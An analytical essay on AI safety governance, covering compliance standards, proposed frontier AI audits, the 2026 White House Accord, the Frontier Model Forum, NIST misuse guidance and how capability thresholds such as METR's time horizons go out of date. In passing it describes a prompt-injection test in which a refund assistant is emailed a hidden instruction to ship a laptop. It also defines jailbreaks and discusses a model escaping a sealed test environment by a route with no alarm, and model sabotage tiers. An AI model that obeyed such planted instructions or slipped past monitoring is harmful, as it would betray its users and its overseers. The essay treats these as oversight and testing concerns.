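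Other rules were sensible but incomplete. The card standard covered only the part of a network that held card data. A company with no protection anywhere else could pass, although an attacker might break into the unprotected part and move from there to the card data. The grid standard required power companies to manage security patches but didn't require them to try the patches on a test system first, and a faulty patch on live equipment could cut off a hospital's electricity.

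The researchers then showed 49 of the concerns to four experts who worked with the standards:

| Standard | Controls | Concerns found | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Experts confirmed 36 of the 49 concerns they were shown, including 35 of the 40 about tax and card data but only one of the nine about the grid. The grid expert, who had helped to write that family of standards, pointed out that other documents in the family strengthen the same systems. Stevens and colleagues deliberately judged each document on its own, so their method probably overstates the danger to a power company that follows all of them. They also favoured the most serious concerns when choosing which to show the experts, so the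 confirmation rate doesn't apply to all 148.

The two New York City officials who reviewed the tax standard dismissed a worry about the names of taxpayers' relatives, because the city always encrypts the whole tax record. The standard didn't require that, so the city was safer than its paperwork could show. An organisation that did only what the standard required would have had the weakness.

This evidence doesn't show that compliance is useless. The researchers studied documents and didn't compare how often break-ins happened at organisations that complied and those that didn't. They mention that the retailer Target passed its card-security audit in September 2013 and suffered a massive data breach that November, but we can't tell from one breach how many others the standard prevented.

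The researchers did improve one of the standards when the body responsible for card security adopted their recommendation to extend the standard's protections to the whole network. They reached that body through a member organisation, because none of the three standards had a clear channel for reporting a flaw. They also contacted the tax authority nine times over three months and received only automated replies.

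### Why outsiders still need records

Paperwork is still worth a developer's time, because without it a bank can't distinguish a team that reviews its assistant's permissions carefully from one that never reviews them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight of self-interested organisations requires evidence. Records also help the team itself. When an engineer leaves, the others may need to know why the refund cap is £50 and not £500.

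This is a good argument against abolishing records, but it doesn't justify every document that regulators ask for. Records that staff produce while doing the work are better evidence than documents they write for an inspector. If the monthly review leads the engineers to remove a permission, the change appears in their code history with a date and a name. Faking a year of such entries takes more effort than writing a policy stating that reviews occur. The startup did something similar when it entered its governance tasks in the same system as all its other work.

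A log can still record a pointless activity. The engineers who review an outdated list every month would log twelve genuine entries a year, and the bank would find nothing wrong with them.

### Explaining, observing and testing

The easiest remedy is to tell developers who benefits from a requirement. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest that the same duty can mean "document your system so you can improve it" or "document it so others can check it", and that their participants engaged much more readily with the first. Stevens and colleagues cite earlier research by Puhakainen and Siponen, who found that training employees to understand compliance standards can make them behave more securely. An explanation should help most where the benefit is real but hard to see. It can't make a regulator's form useful to a programmer. A manager who pretends the form is useful will lose credibility, and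 would do better to explain that outsiders have no other way to check the system.

Observing people at work is a better way to find out whether they follow a policy than reading their compliance records. Hospitals learned how much their records overstated compliance only when somebody stood in the operating room and watched. Software teams are easier to observe because much of their work leaves a trace. If a team is supposed to hold monthly reviews, an auditor could choose three months of the year at random and ask the engineers for whatever those reviews produced. If the team had skipped six reviews that year, the chance of choosing at least one skipped month is about 91%. If it had skipped only two, the chance is about 45%. Even a small sample is therefore likely to expose a policy that a team has largely abandoned, provided that the team doesn't know the months in advance and can't invent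 the evidence afterwards.

To find out whether a policy works, somebody has to test the result. A tester could email the refund assistant a hidden instruction to ship a laptop to a stranger. If the laptop goes out, the reviews have failed, even if the engineers held them diligently. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes a similar point about corporate social responsibility, urging researchers to study how companies' activities affect society and the environment, not only whether companies carry them out.

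Frontier developers can't test outcomes as easily. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less dependable when testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because much more can vary. Testing outcomes is therefore the best check on a refund assistant but only a partial check on a frontier model, so outsiders also have to examine how the frontier company makes its decisions.

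### Outside auditors for frontier developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system for doing this. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information. Checking the claims should reveal policies that staff don't follow. Comparing the practices with outside standards could also reveal policies that staff follow but that achieve nothing, although the audit can't be better than the standards it uses.

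The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, how it protects its secrets, and how it decides whether a model is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They take less on trust and examine more of the organisation at the higher levels, but they could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level.

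The proposal recommends level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even a company that wanted the most thorough audit couldn't get one that would prove it had hidden nothing important.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and several of their recommendations try to prevent it. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers. They would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse if those assumptions stopped holding, for instance because the company had changed the model. A separate body would audit the auditors, much as an American non-profit oversees the firms that audit public companies. Auditors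 would also have to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the AI industry.

These are sensible precautions, but nobody has tried the whole system on an AI company. Its supporters also have a stake in it. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already test models and would presumably carry out some of the audits. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs a non-profit that promotes such audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the non-profit's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which also has staff among the co-authors. Brundage expects insurers to be especially important in spreading audits, since they could refuse to cover a company that hasn't had one.

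Evidence from non-profit organisations suggests that outside evaluation reduces the problem but does not solve it. Brandtner (2021) compared a survey of these organisations with about five million words from their websites. Evaluation restrained them from exaggerating how professionally they were managed, but what they said still often differed from what they did. Ratings also led organisations to play down management practices they actually had. AI companies that expect a rating may likewise start to describe themselves in whatever way scores best.

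### The White House Accord

American companies have now promised a version of such audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which some reports call SpaceXAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

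1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
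4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

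The auditor's task depends on the words "as intended". Suppose a company builds an alarm that warns staff when a model tries to reach the internet from a sealed test environment. The auditor triggers it ten times, a warning appears each time, and the alarm passes. The instruction doesn't require the auditor to check whether anyone would respond before the model had done harm, or whether the model could get out by a route that has no alarm. The auditor would be checking whether the company follows its policy, and the policy could still fail to achieve its purpose. The first layer does specify a result, that models don't break into other systems, so an ambitious auditor could go further and check for that. Whether the auditor may do so will depend on the contract, which the company writes.

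The National Law Review lists what the Accord leaves out, and the omissions match the questions on which Brundage and colleagues are most specific:

| Question | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be an auditor? | Accredited experts who disclose their financial ties | "Independent", with no qualifications or test of independence |
| What do auditors measure against? | The company's own policies, regulations and industry best practice | What the company intended |
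| How do they test? | A standard process, with methods the auditors choose | No method specified |
| What may they see? | Non-public information, including model internals and records of decisions | Not specified |
| Who learns the result? | The board sees the full report, and the public may see a summary | The board committee, with no duty to publish |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a one-page agreement could hardly contain an auditing manual. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. That may fill some of the gaps, but the companies being audited will then help decide what the auditors check.

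The Accord has no legal force. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Until then, a company that hires a lenient auditor or ignores a critical one faces no penalty under the agreement, although Illinois law will separately require independent audits.

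Another difficulty is that companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. A good auditor could use that month, January, to press for demanding standards. But a company could also use it to write standards that its existing controls already meet, and the auditor could then correctly report that those controls were operating as intended.

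## Why developers trust or distrust the bodies that write guidance

The companies that signed the Accord will help develop the standards their auditors use, partly because few other people know what such standards should contain. Readers of guidance often depend on writers in the same position. The four engineers can't check most of the advice on their page, so whether they follow it depends partly on whether they trust its writers.

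Developers might trust a body that writes guidance because its members are experts or have seen how companies actually build and test AI. They might also trust it because it has nothing to gain from one recommendation over another, or because it explains how it reached its advice so that others can check it.

People who know how developers work in practice are often not independent of them. Most people who have seen a frontier developer test a model are current or former employees, or outsiders the company let in, and the company can refuse to readmit a harsh critic. An academic with no ties to the industry can criticise freely but may recommend a test that takes too long to finish before a release. Publishing the method behind the guidance eases the problem, because readers who can follow the reasoning don't have to guess at the writers' motives.

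### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has unusually good access because its members are frontier developers. According to its *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for managing them, support outside research, and have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

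The first requirement excludes downstream developers, universities and non-profit evaluators, which also have no seat on the board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each member company. Four of them have job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs.

Much of the Forum's technical knowledge comes from working groups. In the biology group, experts from inside and outside the member companies discuss possible threats, tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and their meetings informed three of the Forum's briefs. The Forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, so members contributed at most an average of $500,000 each. An organisation this size probably can't employ many specialists, so it has to rely on those at the companies it advises.

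The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which its founding members and philanthropists set up with $12 million for research. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in 2025 that it was closing. Industry money can still pay for work that is inconvenient to the industry. For example, the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which regulators and academics can use to check the members' own models. Its 322 questions measure whether a model can solve practical problems in virus research.

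The case for letting insiders write guidance is that they know what works. Someone who has run a dangerous-capability test knows how long it takes and which steps staff skip when a release is close. Collins's physicists likewise learned to build a laser from people who had already built one. Insiders also hear about problems earlier. In March 2025, the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models, and few companies would tell an outsider about a flaw they hadn't yet fixed.

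The case against trusting the Forum is that insiders will recommend what they already do, and some of the Forum's own descriptions of its work support this. It published a 2024 brief on security practices to explain "how firms currently approach frontier AI security". Another brief highlights an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for more protection. A third sets out the members' early thinking about which biology test results should be public, which should go only to trusted experts, and which should stay private. Companies have good reasons to withhold some of these results, but they might also want to withhold an embarrassing one, and a reader who sees only the public results can't tell why the others were withheld.

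A description of current practice is useful to a company that does less, but it is a poor guide to precautions that none of the six companies has taken, perhaps because they all found them too expensive. Readers should probably give the most weight to Forum advice that is burdensome for its own members to follow, such as holding a review that can suspend a release.

### What the nuclear operators had

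At least one dangerous industry seems to have regulated itself well. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, American plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*. He found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident, and he presents INPO as a powerful force for change. INPO relied on peer inspections, shared incident reports, and pressure from other plants on those that fell behind.

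Peer inspection partly reconciles access with independence. An inspector from another plant knows the work, doesn't answer to the manager of the plant they inspect, and has a reason to be strict, because a second serious accident could turn the public against every plant in the country.

INPO also had help from regulators and insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes nuclear power as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though it cites Rees for this, so it isn't wholly independent evidence. Federal regulators can revoke a plant's licence when peer pressure fails, and the threat of further regulation may keep the operators committed. The industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's inspections to help decide what to cover and how much to charge. Devanney, whose blog is scathing about the federal regulator, adds that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly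 impossible to get. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that in effect made the operators insure one another.

The watchdog group POGO, however, accuses the federal regulator in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* of letting significant safety problems fester for nearly two decades after the accident. If that is right, INPO's inspections left some problems unfixed, and the regulator was a weaker backstop than it looks on paper.

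The Forum's 2025 agreement gives frontier AI a partial version of the shared reports. Its three categories don't mention a company's own lapses, such as a skipped test, even though these lapses are often what another company most needs to hear about.

AI companies have no regular system of peer inspection, though Elon Musk has proposed that competitors test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). No mutual insurer makes them pay for one another's accidents, and no federal agency licenses frontier models. The government can intervene in other ways. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer.

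Competition is another obstacle. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by helping each other. AI companies want the same customers, and one company's accident may bring its rivals business. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious". He warned that people could see such requests as "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to keep others out.

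The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch would face the same suspicion. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan is based on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies plan to run theirs without government oversight, so it would lack the outside authority that helps make FINRA credible.

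### A yardstick from medicine

Doctors also depend on guidance from experts who may have something to gain. In 2011, the US Institute of Medicine set standards for trustworthy clinical guidelines. Four of its requirements apply easily to AI guidance. Authors should disclose their interests, begin with a *systematic review* (a planned search for all the relevant studies), rate the evidence behind each recommendation, and invite outside comment.

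The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a new way to rate *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The framework combines scores for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A company can then fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a useful comparison because a volunteer community wrote it.

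| Requirement | The Forum's jailbreak framework | OWASP's Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed interests | Partly met: the Forum names member companies that contributed | Partly met: OWASP credits its contributors |
| Systematic review | The Forum announced none | Partly met: thousands of incidents, but no review of which precautions work |
| Rated evidence | Not yet: the Forum plans to test the ratings | Partly met: OWASP explains where expert judgement outweighed the incident record |
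| Outside comment | Open until 21 December 2026, after the release of version 1.0 | Members of an open community take part |

Readers need to know contributors' interests as well as their names. The companies behind the jailbreak framework may use it to rate flaws in their own products, and low ratings would make them look better. The Forum supports the release with praise from staff at five member companies. Its annual report lists three of these people as board members, so they are praising the work of an organisation they help to run.

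The Forum's testing plan is more reassuring. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings reflect greater risk. If one competent team rated a jailbreak trivial and another rated it severe, a company could pick whichever rating it preferred. Publishing the results would give outsiders a reason to trust the framework other than who wrote it.

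Medicine's requirements are demanding for a field with as few outcome studies as AI safety. A systematic review of jailbreak ratings might find almost nothing, but that would be useful for readers to know. Writers could also label each recommendation as tested, supported by expert agreement, or simply common practice. This would take little extra work, since they already have to decide why to include each item.

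### Comments on NIST's misuse guidance

NIST has done the most to seek outside comment. It twice asked the public to comment on draft guidance for preventing misuse of foundation models, the general models that others build on. It released the first draft in July 2024 and the second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), six months later.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, wanted a version of evidence ratings in which NIST would give technical guidance where it exists and label other practices "aspirational". A small company that saw the label would know it hadn't missed some well-known method. The label would also suit large companies, because it would be hard to blame them for not achieving a practice described as aspirational.

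The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, two non-profits in NIST's AI consortium, objected that the first draft was too narrow because it excluded bias, discrimination and models' false statements. They argued that these can't be separated from misuse because many kinds of misuse fall hardest on particular groups. For example, fake sexual images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. Image filters also remove pictures of LGBTQ+ people too often, so a safeguard that ignored bias could harm some of the people it was meant to protect.

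Their comments about downstream products matter more to the four engineers. Tests of a foundation model often fail to predict the risks of a product built on it, partly because whoever adapts the model may accidentally weaken its safeguards, and partly because the measure may not suit the product. A model's tendency to agree with its user, for example, might be a fair sign that it could manipulate people, but it hardly matters in an app that only sets reminders. The two organisations wanted NIST to help developers explain this uncertainty to the companies they supply, and to recommend consulting social scientists, public-health experts and the people whom misuse would harm.

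In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents.

NIST said its second draft included two new appendices and changes based on the comments. One commenter, the Center for AI Policy, confirmed part of this in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), which welcomed fuller guidance for the different companies in the supply chain and several changes that matched its earlier requests. The letters are public, so readers can compare what an organisation asked for with whom it represents.

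### A framework that most developers can't read

In June 2026, President Trump ordered US officials to create a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials finished the framework by the start of August but decided to show it only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports.

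The government has expertise in cyber attacks, and the reviews give it excellent access. But a developer outside the process can't see how officials judge a model or how far the three companies influenced the rules. Even the participating companies may have been unsure what the rules covered. A source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that two parts of the definition of a covered model, "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", had no clear meaning.

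The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan reports that some people expect this to help smaller companies because they will face fewer hurdles, while others fear that customers will prefer rivals whose models seem to have government approval. The framework's critics hold different political positions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute attacked the framework as a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than the previous administration's approach.

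Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the White House's records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's reply of 30 October, which withheld all 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security. This is somewhat at odds with an official's comment to Axios in August that the government needn't broadcast something just because it is unclassified. Another 28 withheld records identify "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists.

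Some secrecy may be reasonable, since an attacker could learn from a detailed account of the tests, and a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. Semafor's *View* argues that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the reviews mainly give officials early warning of what is coming. That would mean the framework was never meant to teach developers.

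Customers may still treat a completed review as a mark of safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, so a customer can't find out what the review covered. That would matter to the four engineers if their assistant failed. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that a credible public evaluation helps companies tell whether a failure came from the model or from how they used it.

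De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models and keep some technical details classified. She proposes publishing the rest: which abilities trigger a review, how long it can last, how officials choose who gets early access, how a company can appeal, and yearly figures on outcomes. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so companies knew whether the rules applied to them, but it kept its assessment methods secret. Partial disclosure addresses the security concern better than withholding everything, since an attacker would gain little from knowing how long a review can last or how to appeal.

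### Advice that nobody ranks

Redmiles and colleagues (2020) examined the quality of online security advice and drew attention to the failure to rank it. Even if every recommendation on a list is sound and readers trust it, someone with a free hour may not know which one to follow first.

Writers have understandable reasons to avoid ranking risks. A committee can settle a disagreement by including every member's preferred precaution, and nobody will blame it for an unnecessary item. If it ranks a risk ninth and that risk then causes a disaster, the mistake is easy to see. OWASP accepts this danger when it publishes a ranked list, and the ranking is a large part of the list's value to the four engineers. Ranking also makes disclosure more important, because a company that sells protection against one kind of attack gains if that attack is ranked first.

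None of the developer studies described here directly measured trust in the bodies that write guidance. Some developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed relied on the company behind a model, but that is trust in a supplier. The code reviewers who told Braz and colleagues that a checklist had helped them may not have known or cared who wrote it.

An experiment could separate the effect of trust in the writer from the effect of the advice's quality. Researchers could give developers the same recommendation under the name of the Forum, NIST or a civil-society group, chosen at random, and record who follows it. Some developers could also see a statement of the writer's interests. If neither the name nor the statement made a difference, the Forum's lack of independence would be a smaller obstacle to adoption than its critics suppose, though it would still affect which precautions the Forum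 recommends.

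## How quickly guidance goes out of date, and how it is kept current

Developers can have good reasons to trust an organization and still follow advice it has since replaced. Guidance goes out of date when the hazard or the law changes, when models pass a threshold its writers set, or when the recommended test becomes too easy.

A changed hazard is probably the hardest of these to notice. When the four engineers connect their refund assistant to the warehouse, every item on their page may still be correct, and they can't tell from reading it that one is missing.

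When a model passes a threshold, the guidance becomes obsolete only if it has no further requirements for models above that threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards, which is what a threshold is for. To avoid running out of requirements, METR's sample company policy has developers always define at least one level of risk beyond what their models can do.

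A test *saturates* when the best models complete nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. METR (2026) had to build longer tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less.

Changes in the law prompted both revisions of METR's sample policy in 2025. METR based the April version on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. In August it revised the policy to match the final Code, removing red-teaming and the requirement to define acceptable risk in advance. It also added a duty to give outside evaluators the most capable version of a model. A company still using the April version would do more than the final Code requires on some points and less on others. In November METR revised the policy again, mainly to fit California's SB 53.

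### Measuring how long guidance lasts

Researchers can measure how quickly guidelines go out of date by checking guidelines of different ages. They look for evidence that has appeared since each one was written and ask experts whether each recommendation is still right. They can then estimate, much as doctors estimate patient survival, what share of recommendations is still valid after one year, two years and so on.

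How quickly guidance goes out of date depends on whether we count single recommendations or whole documents. Suppose each recommendation has a 5% chance of going out of date in any year, independently of the others. Half of all recommendations would then last more than 13 years, but a document with 20 of them would have only a 36% chance of still being fully valid after one year. Its writers would have to rewrite it most years if they replaced the whole document whenever one item failed, but if they waited until most of it was wrong, readers would be following some bad advice for many years.

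A *living guideline* avoids this choice, because its writers revise individual recommendations as new evidence arrives. Medical bodies maintain some of their guidelines this way. The writers search for new studies on a schedule and watch a recommendation more closely if it affects an important decision and rests on uncertain evidence, particularly when researchers are likely to publish more soon. They revise a recommendation only if a new study would change the advice or how confident readers should be in it.

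The main drawback is that the work never ends. CSET's merged framework has 258 recommendations. If checking each one against new evidence took an hour, checking them all every month would require more than one and a half full-time staff. Checking the 30 fastest-changing recommendations every month and the rest once a year would take about 49 hours a month, less than a third of one person's time. These figures leave out the harder work of agreeing on new wording. An intermediary that depends on grants may also find it easier to raise money for a new publication than for maintaining an old one.

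The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries and first published in January 2025, has moved partly in this direction. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they added an interim update because a single annual report could not keep up. In the months after the first edition, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The report summarises evidence for policymakers and doesn't instruct developers. The update is also a separate document, so someone who saved the January edition has to find out that it exists.

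### Maximum scores from 2024

METR's template for companies well behind the leaders allows inexpensive tests while models stay below maximum scores that the company chooses. METR advises setting the general maximums conservatively below the best results of early 2024, but its reference scores for MMLU include results from later models, with 85.7% for a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 91.8% for o1, which OpenAI released in full that December. A company that set its maximum just below o1's score would be using a later and higher standard than METR advises.

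These benchmarks no longer provide much information about leading models. GPT-4o had already scored 91.0% on HumanEval, a programming test, so later models could improve on its score by at most nine percentage points. The benchmarks can still serve METR's purpose of identifying models weak enough to need little testing.

Using old maximum scores as the threshold for testing also errs on the side of caution. As AI gets cheaper to build, more small companies will have models that exceed the top scores of 2024, and will have to test them thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Some will resent the expense, but a model doesn't become safer because other companies have built stronger ones.

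A careless update to the template can be dangerous. METR marks "early 2024" as an example, so a company adapting the template might reasonably change it to "late 2025" to look current. But METR's sample policy records that the developers of three 2025 models (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) took precautions because the models might already give dangerous help with biological weapons. If the company took its new reference scores from models like these, it could class a similar model as too weak to need serious testing.

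The template sets separate maximum scores for hazardous subjects, which might still catch such a model if the company didn't change them. METR suggests setting these maximums well below the scores of both human experts and leading models. Experts' scores are the steadier reference because they don't rise with each model release. On BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory procedures in biology, the average expert scored 38.4% and o1 scored 33%.

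### How long an eight-hour threshold lasts

The August 2025 version of METR's sample policy includes a risk tier for AI research. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

METR publishes a similar measure of what models can do. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month.

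If horizons double at a steady rate, the time until a model reaches a fixed threshold is:

*t* = *d* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

Here *d* is the doubling time, *T* is the threshold and *H* is the starting horizon. Eight hours is 3.5 times GPT-5's horizon, or about 1.8 doublings away. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, so a reader in August 2025 could have expected the threshold to last about a year.

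It lasted about half that. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The uncertainty was very large, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the model might still have been below eight. Lee also gives about three hours for GPT-5, higher than METR's original estimate, which makes some difference to the calculation:

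| Horizon in August 2025 | Doubling time | Life of an 8-hour threshold | Life of a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 7 months | 12.7 months | 28.9 months |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 3.6 months | 6.5 months | 14.9 months |
| 3 hours | 7 months | 9.9 months | 26.2 months |
| 3 hours | 3.6 months | 5.1 months | 13.5 months |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report the faster rate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, a public model would reach 40 hours near the end of January 2027.

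Measurements from different sets of tasks don't give a reliable trend. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's estimate. But METR changed the tasks in between, and the February figure was very uncertain.

By the same formula, if ability doubles every 3.6 months, a threshold has to be ten times current ability to last one year, and about 100 times to last two. A threshold should be set where the danger begins, even if models will reach that level within months, but guidance writers who want a durable number may be tempted to choose one that is too high to give any warning.

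### The same threshold on real work

METR's horizon can't establish whether a model has reached the August tier, because the tier refers to "realistic machine learning projects" and METR mostly measures software tasks with answers a computer can check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finish real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. For tasks of two to four hours, it rose from 23% to 46%. On this evidence, OpenAI's agents were still below 50% in October even on the two-to-four-hour tasks, which are half as long as those in the tier that a model had apparently passed on METR's tests eight months earlier.

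Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. He has a good point about forecasts that treat a benchmark task as if it were a day in the office. But OpenAI's figures also depend on which jobs its staff hand over and how well they explain them. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A company could therefore be above or below the threshold depending on which of its projects it counted.

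METR has added tasks that require more judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The human times are also uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, so a task listed as eight hours may take an expert five hours or twelve.

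A developer who copied the threshold without understanding the measure could compare it with METR's published horizon and consider the matter settled, without first asking whether the tasks resembled the company's research.

### From eight hours to forty

METR had changed the tier before any model reached it. The November 2025 version of the sample policy came out just over three months after the August one:

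| AI research tier | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of project completed half the time | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| Alternative test | Researchers' work more than twice as fast | The same, with a definition |
| Protection of model weights | Against most malicious attackers | Against leading hacking organisations |
| Limits on AI agents inside the company, and logs of their work | Required | Moved to a separate tier for sabotage |

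The change log describes this change as "More clearly defined loss of control risk tiers". The definition is clearer, but someone reading only the log would probably not guess that the project had grown from a day's work to a week's. METR does link to a line-by-line comparison of the two versions, where readers can find the new number.

It is hard to say whether the change was an improvement or a retreat. METR demanded stronger protection at the new level, and a model that can do a day's work may not be able to set off the runaway progress that the tier is meant to prevent. OpenAI's finding that humans are still central to its research supports the second point. But under the August version, a company whose model could do 12-hour tasks would have needed a written argument, approved by an outside organisation, that the model would not sabotage the company. Task length would no longer have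 triggered that requirement under the November version.

The limits and logs also became harder to trigger. They now apply to models that could sabotage the company's safety work, and one test for this is whether a model can complete tasks of more than eight hours 80% of the time. GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks 80% of the time, less than a fifth of the task length it could manage 50% of the time. If the ratio is similar for later models, a model at the eight-hour threshold could complete tasks of about 44 hours 50% of the time.

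For hacking, METR instead kept the existing eight-hour tier and added a 40-hour tier with stricter safeguards. A company whose model passes eight hours still has to act, and it knows what the next tier will require. Adding a tier is usually safer than moving one because it leaves the earlier requirements in place.

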